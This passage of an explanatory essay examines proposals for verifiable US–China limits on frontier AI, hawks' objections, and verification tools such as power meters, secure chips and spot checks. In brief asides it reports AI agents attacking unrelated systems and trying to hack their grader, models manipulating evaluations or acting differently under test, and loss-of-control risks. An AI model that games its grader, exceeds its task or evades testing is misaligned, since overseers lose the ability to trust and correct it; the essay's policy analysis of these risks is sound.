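# Verification-first diplomacy and the case to hawks for US–China AI agreements

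## What a verification-first agreement on AI would be

A verification-first agreement on artificial intelligence is a proposed deal, usually between the United States and China, in which both countries would limit their most advanced AI and each could check whether the other was complying. The deal is called "verification-first" because supporters make this checking the main selling point, the first condition or the first task. No such agreement exists yet, but the two governments have reached smaller ones. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, though neither side has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge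 of military AI* (2026).

Proposals differ a lot in how much they would restrict. One of the strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), calls for a coalition led by the US and China to limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous AI research. The coalition would hold back superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until it can be developed without risking catastrophe. Today's safe applications would stay available.

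In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, asks for something looser. Training would continue, but the development of the most advanced AI would be "paced", meaning its speed would be deliberately controlled so that safety work can keep up. He wants the US and other democracies to seek whatever cooperation they can get from authoritarian governments, without underestimating how hard it would be to check compliance.

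### Rivals with some dangers in common

Both governments treat AI as a contest. Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins" and that regulation could let China overtake the US, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Washington bars China from getting the most advanced AI chips and accuses it of extracting capabilities from American models, while Beijing accuses Washington of trying to build a monopoly.

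In the AI race, slowing down seems to help the other side. Wagman (2026), a Harvard fellow who used to chair Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, describes this problem as symmetrical in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones continue at full speed, she writes, Washington could lose its advantage in what may be the century's most consequential technology. If Beijing holds its companies back while believing that American labs are advancing in secret, it has every reason to defect. So a government that would prefer both countries to slow down may still race, because it cannot see what the other is doing. It most fears breakout, where one side breaks an agreement and gains a decisive advantage before the other can respond.

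American suspicion is partly about China's motives. NIPP (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in AI models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up.

Better checking would ease the fear of cheating, but it would do much less to ease the fear that the terms favour the rival even if everybody keeps them. In his essay, Amodei asked for both cooperation with China and continued restrictions on its chip purchases, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) repeats both requests. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Inspections could not resolve that complaint, because it concerns what China would be giving up.

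In this debate, a hawk is an official or analyst who treats China mainly as a rival to outcompete and is skeptical of agreements with it. A representative example is Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. McGuire says that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments. Such doubts do not follow party lines. When Semafor asked senators about an AI channel with Beijing, the Republican James Lankford supported some dialogue, while the Democrat Richard Blumenthal questioned whether China could be trusted.

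Some people with hawkish instincts want narrow cooperation with China. Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy, visited China in 2026 as a self-described sceptic of broad cooperation. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Beall proposes a "competition floor". The US would compete without restraint and tighten its export controls above the floor, while the two countries would coordinate below it on dangers that cross borders. Beall argues that an AI threat from a Chinese or American company also endangers the company's own country.

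A shared-risk limit is a restriction that both countries accept for this sort of reason. The usual example of a shared risk is loss of control, which *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes as AI systems becoming too autonomous and capable for humans to reliably oversee and correct. Wagman adds AI that copies itself or speeds up the development of its own successors, and catastrophic biological or cyber harm. Amodei points to an incident at OpenAI, another leading American company, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

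A shared risk makes cheating less tempting, because the cheater is also in danger, but it does not remove the temptation. A government that believes the danger is real may still be tempted to go faster in secret if it thinks its own engineers can manage the risk.

### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting information about what the other side is doing. Verification means using that information and other evidence to judge whether the other side is keeping an agreement. People often use the two words interchangeably.

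One possible agreement, discussed in War on the Rocks, a US defence and strategy magazine, would require the US and China to declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size. Size is measured by training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, and the cutoff is called a compute threshold.

Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 10^26 calculations. An American satellite photographs a new Chinese data centre, and the power lines and cooling equipment suggest about 100,000 advanced chips. If each chip can do 10^15 calculations a second, and training uses 40% of that in practice, the site does 4 × 10^19 a second. It would reach the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and it has been running for two months without any declaration from China.

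So far this is monitoring plus some arithmetic, and the photographs cannot settle whether China has broken the agreement. The building would look much the same from above if its chips had spent those two months answering questions from millions of users, which the agreement allows. Or the company may have trained three separate models, each below the threshold. Whether that is a violation depends on whether they count as one run under the agreement.

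To judge compliance, American officials would need a clear definition of a training run and some evidence from inside the building, in addition to the photographs. They would also have to decide how much confidence is enough, a standard governments call "adequate verification."

Verification means comparing evidence of what a state is doing with a rule. The evidence can come from national technical means, which are a state's own tools for watching another from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence. It can also come from on-site inspections, in which inspectors from the other side or an international body visit a facility that the agreement covers. If the rule is vague, even very good monitoring may not show whether a state has complied. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, defines verifiability as the extent to which states can determine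 whether others are complying, and says that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on it.

Verification in a US–China agreement also has to convince the other government. Amodei wants AI companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic has committed to doing so. Wagman replies that this solves the problem only within the company, because the Chinese government would still need a reason to believe the evaluators.

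### "Trust, but verify"

Advocates of AI agreements often quote Ronald Reagan's phrase "trust, but verify". Reagan learned it in Russian from Suzanne Massie, an American writer on Russian culture who advised him during his presidency and used the phrase as the title of her memoir (Vassar's *Suzanne Rohrbach Massie ’52*, 2014). Wilson Center's *Reagan's Evolving Views of Russians and their Relevance Today* places the lesson just before his 1986 summit with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik. The Russian is *doveryai, no proveryai*, which rhymes. Massie and Reagan both called it old, but the great nineteenth-century collection of Russian proverbs contains nothing like it, so it may be fairly recent.

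Reagan most famously used the maxim "trust, but verify" on 8 December 1987, when he and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating their countries' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. In the transcript, Reagan (1987), *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, Gorbachev interrupts, "You repeat that at every meeting." Reagan answered "I like it", then praised "the most stringent verification regime in history", with each side's inspection teams living on the other's territory.

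Reagan's wording includes trust, even if only out of politeness, but later versions drop it. In a July 2020 speech reproduced in CSIS's *From Competition to Confrontation with China*, Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, said that with the Chinese Communist Party "we must distrust and verify". He meant that Americans should judge China by its behaviour and ignore what its leaders say; he was not offering Beijing an agreement.

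Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, starts from the same lack of trust but argues that cooperation should not wait until trust is rebuilt. Dong, who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, would have the two countries build the technical means of verification now, while trust is scarce, so that they need less trust to cooperate.

"Verify, don't trust" makes the agreement depend entirely on verification, though it may be the safer slogan for a sceptical audience. Under Reagan's wording, a government can accept a clause it cannot fully check, because it has other reasons to expect the partner to comply. A negotiator who has promised Congress that the deal requires no trust will find such a clause much harder to defend. Wagman, who wants a pact for "a world without trust", concedes that perfect verification is impossible. She aims to make cheating easy enough to detect,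 and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement is the rational choice.

### A selling point, a condition or a research task

Someone who says that an AI agreement needs verification could be making any of three claims. People often conflate them, but someone can hold one and reject the others without contradiction.

Sometimes it is a claim that sceptics will accept a deal if they are told they can check it. Reagan's proverb "went a long way toward placating right-wing conservatives" with deep reservations about the missile treaty, according to the 1988 Los Angeles Times article *President Is a Proverb-ial Storyteller With Russians*. Advocates of AI limits hope the same promise will work again. An article in Persuasion, for instance, calls for an international ban on superintelligence under a "trust but verify" regime. The claim is true only if promising verification makes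 hawks more willing to accept a deal.

If verification is a condition of an agreement, nobody signs until the checking would work. Wagman's reasoning leads toward this view, since she holds that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. A hawk can hold this view without finding the deal any more attractive, and can even insist on the condition because he expects that nobody will meet it.

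Verification can also be treated as a research task, because the tools for it still need to be built. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let people control the pace of automated AI development. The version that Willison (2026) quotes has 1,324 signatures. Building these tools commits nobody to a limit, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they are for a slowdown that may or may not prove necessary.

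Some of the work has begun. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo lists statements it would like to make provable. One is that a set of chips is only running a finished model, not training a new one, which is the missing fact in the data centre example. Amodo is a hardware firm that builds verification tools, so it has an interest in the research going ahead.

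A government could pay for verification research and still sign a pledge that nobody can check, because funding the research doesn't make verification a condition of signing.

One sentence from Anthropic shows how the three claims can be confused. A meaningful pause in AI development, the company wrote, "would also require that each can verify that the others have actually stopped". A senator who worries about Chinese cheating can read this as reassurance that American companies would stop only if Chinese ones demonstrably did. The head of a research agency can read it as a reason to fund work on verification. An official who never wanted a pause can read it as permission to continue development, since nobody can yet verify that others have stopped.

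CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the sentence and discusses it as an obstacle, under a heading about why the AI race can't slow down. Anthropic made that reading easy by adding that earlier verification regimes, including the one for the 1987 treaty, took decades to build, and that "We don't have that long." But Amodei also signed "Pacing the Frontier", which treats closing the same gap as work to start now.

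The senator, the agency head and the reluctant official would all be quoting Anthropic accurately, but they would act quite differently. For policy, which reaction is most common matters more than which reading is correct. Stressing verification could bring hawks to accept limits on AI, or it could give everyone a respectable reason to wait.

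## The case that verification can bring hawks to an agreement

The case to hawks starts from things they already believe. China is a rival, its promises are worth little, and the United States should stay ahead. Advocates grant all of this and argue that it still leaves room for a certain kind of agreement. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Some AI dangers, such as loss of control, threaten the US and China alike.
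2. Hawks resist limits mainly because they expect China to cheat.
3. Verification can expose cheating early enough for the US to respond.
4. So a verified limit can serve a hawk's own aims. It restrains the rival's most dangerous work and shows Washington what the rival is doing.

If the argument works, hawks could accept an agreement without becoming any friendlier to China. The agreement could also limit dangerous research that export controls can't stop, because a country without the best chips can still do such research with the chips it has.

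Few advocates defend every step of the argument. Most argue either that the danger is shared or that the US could catch cheating, and assume that cheating is hawks' main worry.

### A danger that American strength does not remove

Mark Beall has made the case in the hawks' own terms since at least May 2025. In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), he told technologists and policymakers that America was in two races, one with China for economic and military supremacy, which America had to dominate, and one toward superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time. He thought the US probably needed "a grand bargain with the Chinese" for the second race, alongside tighter export controls and stronger military deterrence. He said the US should tell Beijing that America would outcompete it, "but we are not suicidal, and diplomacy is on the table." He did not explain how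 anyone would verify compliance with the bargain.

A month later, he took the same argument to a House committee on competition with China and added verification to it. In his written testimony, Beall (2025) told members that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and that if "appropriate verification measures" were possible, "then maybe there could be a deal." He was more cautious at the hearing itself. According to the transcript (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), he suggested a narrow dialogue only if very powerful and uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, and assured members that he was not proposing to send Beijing "Facebook friend requests". When the chairman asked about smuggling, he backed the Chip Security Act, a bill to track advanced chips after sale. He also told the committee that the US could speed up while slowing China down.

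Beall's precedent was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the superpowers stepped back from nuclear war. He did not mention Reagan in his written testimony or opening statement. Fear pushed the rivals into restraint in the Cuban crisis, so it supports the claim that danger can bring enemies together but does little to support the claim that verification can. Reagan's missile treaty supports the second claim, because inspectors checked a signed limit.

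By May 2026 verification had dropped out of Beall's argument again. In Townhall, he rested his "competition floor" on American leverage and on mutual threat, which he called "the foundation that holds strong even when there is no trust". He wrote that the Biden administration's AI talks with China in Geneva in 2024 produced nothing because Washington had no leverage, and that it now has some because it controls inputs China needs to reach the frontier. He asked the summit only for one sentence in a joint statement acknowledging shared AI risk and an official on each side with authority to build the coordination. Neither step requires inspection. A hawk might accept the floor because it requires so little, so acceptance would not show whether verification could persuade the same hawk to accept a real limit.

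Kelly and colleagues, writing about the China trip that Beall took with them, also argue from the shared danger. They say that cooperating on it is "not a concession" but a strategic choice. The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* makes a similar case to Trump personally. Ahead of Xi's September 2026 visit to Washington, it said Trump "literally wrote the book on the art of the deal" and urged him to secure a strong international agreement, arguing that reckless competition makes loss of control more likely.

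That is an appeal to a president's self-image more than to hawkish doctrine, and it is not new. Jason Hausenloy, an independent safety researcher, made it in RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), citing Trump's ambition to win the Nobel Peace Prize. Hausenloy expected hawks to object and advised Trump to dismiss them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought up the same prize in September 2026. Trump was unmoved, and three days later posted that the only guardrail America needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*. The same day, China's foreign ministry called the American discussion "fear-mongering".

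### Making cheating visible and expensive

A hawk can agree that runaway AI would hurt everyone and still expect China to cheat. Wagman answers this worry more directly than Beall does, and she begins by changing what the two sides would be agreeing to. She thinks a permanent speed limit for AI is unrealistic. Instead the two countries would settle in advance on the warning signs that should make both of them brake. Her examples include:

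- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research on their own
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
- sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual jumps in the use of computing power.

When a dangerous capability appears to be approaching faster than the safeguards against it, specified development steps would slow or pause before anyone reaches that capability. The two governments would have to agree only on what counts as a catastrophe, not on censorship, surveillance or military AI.

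Hawks could find this easier to accept than a cap, because America gives up nothing until the warning signs appear. But it would be hard to verify. Satellites can detect some of a jump in computing power. A Chinese lab knows how much of its research is done by AI and whether a model there has tried to fool its testers, but Washington mostly doesn't. A government that wanted to keep going could fail to report the signs.

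Wagman's standard, that countries should not benefit from cheating, becomes more exact as an inequality. Let G be what a country gains by cheating undetected, L what it loses if the other side catches it, and p the chance of getting caught. Cheating leaves the country worse off on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)G, or p is greater than G/(G + L). The chance of getting caught therefore has to be above 50% if the gain and the loss are equal, and above 90% if the gain is nine times the loss.

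This helps her case for modest agreements, where cheating brings a modest advantage, but hurts it for superintelligence, where the advantage could be decisive and permanent. To deter cheating there, detection has to be close to certain or the penalty enormous. Hausenloy chose a large penalty. The US would find data centres by their power consumption, put location trackers on AI chips, and threaten cyberattacks on any site that broke the deal. That might satisfy a hawk, but it's closer to an ultimatum than to an agreement. Hausenloy argued that the US could unilaterally stop China from building superintelligence if it had to.

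Outsiders must also be able to see whether a country is following the rule. Mike Lyons, a West Point graduate and combat veteran, proposed a military agreement in RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026). In 2024 Xi gave the Biden administration a verbal commitment that humans would keep final authority over the use of nuclear weapons. Lyons wanted Trump to get this in writing and "make it verifiable", with the rigour that Washington once applied to counting warheads. The two sides could then move on to crisis hotlines, testing standards and red lines for AI in battle management. Lyons agrees with sceptics that Beijing can't be trusted. His model is SALT, the US–Soviet arms talks of the 1970s, which he says worked because both sides thought no agreement was riskier than an imperfect one.

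Lyons does not explain how to verify this pledge, which is unusually hard to check. Inspectors can count warheads, but to confirm that a human really decides whether to launch them, they would have to examine software, procedures and training in the part of each military that is least likely to admit foreigners. Even a perfect inspection would show only how the system was set up that day. So a hawk who demands verification would have good reason to reject the proposal, even though keeping the pledge would require less sacrifice than almost any other in the debate.

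### The Chinese version

Dong, arguing from the Chinese side, says verification should come before trust. Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections, so neither side had to count on the other's good intentions. Dong concedes, as American hawks often argue, that a safety pledge without outside verification offers Washington "scant reassurance, however sincere it may be".

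Under the technical methods Dong describes, independent testers would check a model's most worrying abilities before release. After release, the system would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Dong admits that models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test, so a one-off certificate would offer little assurance. Checking would have to be continuous, independent and jointly designed.

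All of this would verify that a particular model is safe, but American hawks mostly worry about a large training run that China has not declared. Tamper-evident records from a declared model would not reveal one. Dong and an American hawk could therefore both endorse "trust, but verify" while wanting to verify different things.

No inspection would settle another of Dong's complaints, that terms such as "frontier threshold" and "responsible scaling" have become tools of industrial policy that give export controls "a respectable name".

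### Paying for the tools first

The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) avoids most of these disputes because it asks only that Washington back international work on ways to pace automated AI research. Its signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, warn that such research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They also note that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

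The statement does not mention China or verification, set a threshold, or propose a pause. It also does not say who should run the international effort or what would justify using the tools. These omissions probably helped it gather signatures, because people who disagree about slowing down can agree that the option should exist. The personal comments under the statement range from Leo Gao of OpenAI, who writes that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", to John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, who writes only of a "possible need" for coordination mechanisms. But the statement does not explain how America would know that China was pacing too, which is the part that matters to hawks.

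In August the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, tried to turn the request into a plan, with 23 recommendations for American policy. The institute defines pacing more narrowly than many of the signatories might. The government and AI companies would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. A company that crossed one of those thresholds would have incentives to move chips and staff into safety research or into spreading existing AI. The institute doesn't claim that anyone needs to do this yet, and it chose measures it thinks are worth having even if the danger never arrives.

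Verification matters to them because the blunt alternatives are so unattractive. Without better tools, they write, a reliable international agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns, and "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. They describe four kinds of technology:

- Meters attached to a data centre would record things like power use. Training usually draws more power, in large synchronised peaks, while running a finished model draws less and more evenly.
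- Security features in the chips themselves would report facts about the code they are running.
- Spot checks would re-run a small sample of a data centre's work to see whether it matches what the owner declared. As with a tax audit, the possibility of a check does much of the deterring.
- An AI inspector that both sides trust would look at secret material, give a minimal answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and then have its memory wiped.

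Meters could show whether chips had been training a model or answering users, the fact missing from the earlier data centre example. But nobody has shown that meters would still work if an operator disguised one kind of work as the other. None of the four is mature. Barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, even by what the authors call optimistic measures.

To change that, they want a consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. It would first give researchers hardware to experiment on. Cost is a real obstacle, since a single rack-scale system can cost over $3 million and an ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions. The consortium would also run prize competitions. In the most ambitious one, each team would operate a small cluster and sign mock agreements with the others, for example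 to run finished models but train no new ones. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated.

The consortium would then coordinate a pilot data centre that is fully verifiable. A meter or secure chip can work in the lab and still be too slow, too expensive or too easy to get around in a working facility. The pilot would combine the components, run serious AI workloads on them, and let American intelligence agencies and other skilled attackers look for ways to evade them. The proposal anticipates several rounds of this work.

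Even a perfect verifiable data centre would not reveal a second one hidden somewhere else, so the plan also has intelligence agencies develop unilateral monitoring, using satellites, infrared sensors, intercepted communications, human sources and records of the chip supply chain. The plan would also rely on this monitoring if the two governments wanted a deal before the new technology was ready, because the agencies would then have to do most of the checking.

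This is the easiest part of verification to persuade a hawk to support, because it doesn't need China's permission and is useful whether or not there is ever an agreement.

### Adding tighter chip controls

The same report recommends making the American lead much longer. It estimates that the US has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and models about eight months ahead, and that the computing advantage could grow to more than a hundredfold. To achieve that, Washington would stop China from buying the lithography machines that Chinese factories still import to make AI chips. It would also stop China from getting or using American chips through approved sales, smuggling, production through third-country front companies, and rented cloud computing. If Washington also acted to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, the lead might in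 the best case grow to more than two years.

Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the shorter version of their report, that a longer lead gives more time to manage the risks and increases American leverage in negotiations.

A hawk might also find the pairing sensible for a reason the authors don't spell out. A longer lead gives the US more time to detect cheating before it falls behind, so verification can be less perfect. Suppose the US stopped completely, China secretly carried on at full speed, and American intelligence took five months to notice. With an eight-month lead, the US would still be three months ahead. With a two-year lead, it could miss the cheating for a year and a half and still have time to restart.

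Unfortunately, unlike the US, China has no lead to use up, so secret American progress would widen the existing gap. China would therefore need faster and more reliable verification than the US does, and each new chip control increases that need.

Chinese officials and experts already suspect that the safety argument is a way of keeping them behind. Catherine Thorbecke, writing in Jewish World Review, notes that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. She thinks Beijing takes the risks seriously, and that the hard part is persuading its officials that AI safety is not "another name for holding China back". A reader in Beijing could find both a plan for AI safety and a plan to hold China back in the Institute for Progress report.

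Beall's Chinese contacts gave him a similar message. They complained about export controls, limits on remote computing and blacklisted companies, always in that order, before asking to talk about managed risk instead of competition. When he told one counterpart that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build toward nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Beall takes the complaints and the request that followed as proof that pressure works. They may be, since the controls clearly had his contacts' attention. But the request may also be an attempt to get the pressure lifted, and Beall's own proposal rules out lifting it.

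Chip controls also give Washington bargaining power only if China believes that Washington would relax them in return for something. None of the paper's 23 recommendations specifies a control that America would give up. The paper does offer China a different reason to cooperate, which is that dangerous capabilities will spread as training gets more efficient, and Chinese companies will eventually face the same risks as American ones. That is a reason for Beijing to take its own precautions, but a weaker reason to sign a limit while China is a hundredfold behind in computing power.

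Lyons had a different view of what would persuade Beijing. He thought Trump arrived at the May summit with "diminished leverage", and that Trump's best asset was the credibility to propose rules that constrain both sides equally. Tighter chip controls would make that credibility harder to use.

The controls would also make verification easier in one way and harder in another. If nearly all the world's AI chips came from American chipmakers, as the Institute for Progress wants, a registry of sales would make it much easier to estimate how much computing power China has. But controls also encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips are missing from any registry. Beall told Congress that an estimated 100,000 advanced chips had been smuggled into China in one year. To make an honest declaration under an AI agreement, China would have to list those chips and so admit to the smuggling.

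Who builds the tools is also a problem. Dong wants both countries to design verification together. The Institute for Progress would begin with an American consortium, and concedes in a footnote that US government involvement might reduce foreign confidence in the technology. It accepts this risk because it thinks speed matters more. It does recommend using the AI dialogue with China to discuss which technologies each side would use and whether to involve outside auditors. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held that dialogue in September.

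As written, the package is better suited to persuading hawks than Beijing, and hawks may support it for its chip controls rather than for the prospect of an agreement. Congress already has bills on the chip controls, one of which was on course for inclusion in the annual defence bill when the report came out, while the verification consortium does not exist yet. A hawk could vote for the controls and fund the satellites without ever pursuing an agreement. Washington could make the offer more attractive to China by promising to relax some controls in exchange for verified limits, but those controls are the reason many hawks would support the package.

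## The hawks' case against any AI agreement with China

A hawk can support chip controls and satellite monitoring and still reject an AI agreement with China. Hawks who do so give different reasons, and better verification would address only some of them.

### Pressure before talks

Chris McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on US–Russia arms control policy in Trump's first term, and he later led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council. In his article for CFR, published just before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he accepts that the two countries share some dangers, such as a terrorist using an AI model to develop a biological weapon, and that they will have to cooperate in the long run. But he argues that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith now.

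McGuire argues that China's leaders worry more about falling further behind America than about terrorists, and that they see safety talks as a way to get technology. His evidence is the 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the US sent technical experts, who outlined the greatest shared risks, and China sent diplomats, who complained about chip controls. He adds that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the country's decline. China also never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. By McGuire's account, US–Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing of substance until that crisis, and the two countries signed a hotline agreement and a partial test ban the following year.

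He therefore expects China to refuse any limit that would stop it from catching up. He writes that even a signed agreement would be "impossible to verify" and that China would be unlikely to keep it.

McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen its chip controls and hope for good faith, or wait for an AI disaster that frightens China into cooperating. The third option, which he prefers, is to close every loophole in the controls and let the American lead grow, while holding a dialogue limited to safety. He argues that if China were far behind, it would fear American AI enough to want a deal that put even modest limits on that AI. He also thinks China would be more likely to comply, because superior American models would help Washington catch and punish cheating.

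That last step is hard to reconcile with "impossible to verify". If American AI could catch Chinese cheating later, verification is possible in principle, and McGuire gives no technical reason why it can't work now. His claim makes more sense if he means that the US lead is currently too short for Washington to be sure of detecting a violation and making China regret it. Read this way, his position is closer to the Institute for Progress's than it sounds. Both want the controls tightened, but the institute would build the verification tools in the meantime.

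In May 2026, McGuire put the American lead at eight months and thought much tighter controls could extend it to eighteen or twenty-four. He also estimated that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms that year.

Other estimates of production are similar. In June testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith cited figures that put 2026 production at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips for Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, and roughly 6.89 million for the US. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese-made memory. But these figures cover only the chips China makes. Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent American chips, so China's share of the computing power in use is larger than its share of production.

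The lead itself is less certain. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put it at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans* (2026). On that estimate, the US has much less time to notice cheating and respond.

If the pressure works and the US gets two years ahead, McGuire's deal would require it to limit its own AI just when it had the least need to. It's not clear that he would want that. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a podcast episode from spring 2026, he said that managing AI jointly with China would be "profoundly more risky" than having a significant American advantage. He also said that a longer lead is better than a shorter one no matter how far ahead the US already is. Someone who believes this has no obvious point at which to stop extending the lead and start negotiating,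 and in the meantime no agreement would limit dangerous research in either country.

McGuire accepts cooperation on specific safety tools. His example is the US's quiet work with Moscow on coded locks that make a nuclear weapon less useful to a thief. Such cooperation limits neither side's arsenal, so neither side has to verify anything.

Some of his evidence about Beijing is open to dispute. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) gives a similar account of who attended the Geneva talks, but calls the lineup a mismatch, which better preparation might fix. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, considers 2026 a much better time for AI diplomacy than 2024.

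One of McGuire's predictions has also been partly tested. He called nuclear weapons, the subject of the two countries' 2024 pledge, "likely a class of one", because he thought neither side would give up the advantages of AI for any other military capability. Six months later, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is much broader than the nuclear pledge, but it may restrict the two militaries very little. A commander who approves a list of targets drawn up by AI is "involved", so either military could keep the agreement and still use AI almost everywhere.

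Washington has not tried maximum pressure either. In November 2026 a House committee said the US had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline listed by the Council on Foreign Relations among McGuire's press appearances. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds say American controls will most likely fall somewhere between dealmaking with China and robust enforcement. So nobody yet knows whether a longer lead would get Beijing to negotiate on McGuire's terms.

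### A technology that nobody can count

McGuire would negotiate eventually, but Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, would not. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They consider it a "category error" to treat AI as a kind of weapon. Arms control works by counting things and capping the number. AI is a general-purpose technology. In the course of one day a single model might turn out legal briefs, phishing emails and protein designs, and an inspector's inventory would show no change. What countries really compete over, in their view, is chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and they say that inspections and ceilings work for none of these. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely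 wrote the section that makes this argument, with their editing.)

Their example is persuasive about how people use a finished model. An agreement that banned phishing but allowed legal briefs would be hopeless to inspect. But most of the limits under discussion apply to how models are made. Scher and colleagues, for instance, would restrict the scale of training, and a very large training run needs many chips in one place or in close coordination. Whether inspectors could measure that well enough is a technical question that the legal brief example doesn't answer.

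Dodge and Hochberg's other main argument would apply even if AI were easy to count. In the US and allied countries, treaties become law and courts enforce them. An American company that broke an AI limit would face prosecution, and its own employees might report it. In China, they argue, the Communist Party would make sure that the limit was not obeyed. The treaty would then bind only the US and its allies, which Dodge and Hochberg think is why Beijing wants one. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements.

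The hawks are right that the two systems differ, but the difference could also make an agreement easier to enforce in China. A Chinese government that wanted its companies to stop could probably make them without waiting for a court. So the hawks' argument depends on what Beijing wants, not on what it can enforce. Verification is meant for this case, since it gives Washington evidence that doesn't depend on Chinese courts or goodwill.

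Instead of an agreement, Dodge and Hochberg want the US and its allies to deny China the inputs to AI: chips, cloud access, chipmaking tools, designs, software and talent. They cite estimates that the West's control of these inputs could last five to ten years, and think good policy could make it last closer to ten. They admit that current enforcement has gaps. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg take these gaps as proof that nobody could enforce an AI treaty.

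But leaks are a problem for the hawks' own policy too. To deny China chips, including "the chips already in the wild", Washington must know where the chips are. It would need the same information to check a limit on training, so if it can't track chips well enough for a treaty, it will also have trouble enforcing an embargo.

Dodge and Hochberg could reply that leaks matter less in an embargo than in a treaty. They don't make this argument, but it seems to me their best one. An embargo that stops 80% of the chips still slows China down a lot, and it doesn't limit American AI. Under a treaty that catches 80% of violations, the US may make no progress while China finishes the one secret project that matters.

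### Open exit and secret violation

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is friendlier to diplomacy. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, from early May 2026, supports continuous talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels with Beijing, but opposes any binding limit. It gives two historical warnings.

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the US, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships. The limits seemed to work for about a decade. In 1934, Japan announced that it was leaving, and it later built without restriction. The countries that had kept to the treaty had spent years planning their fleets around its limits.

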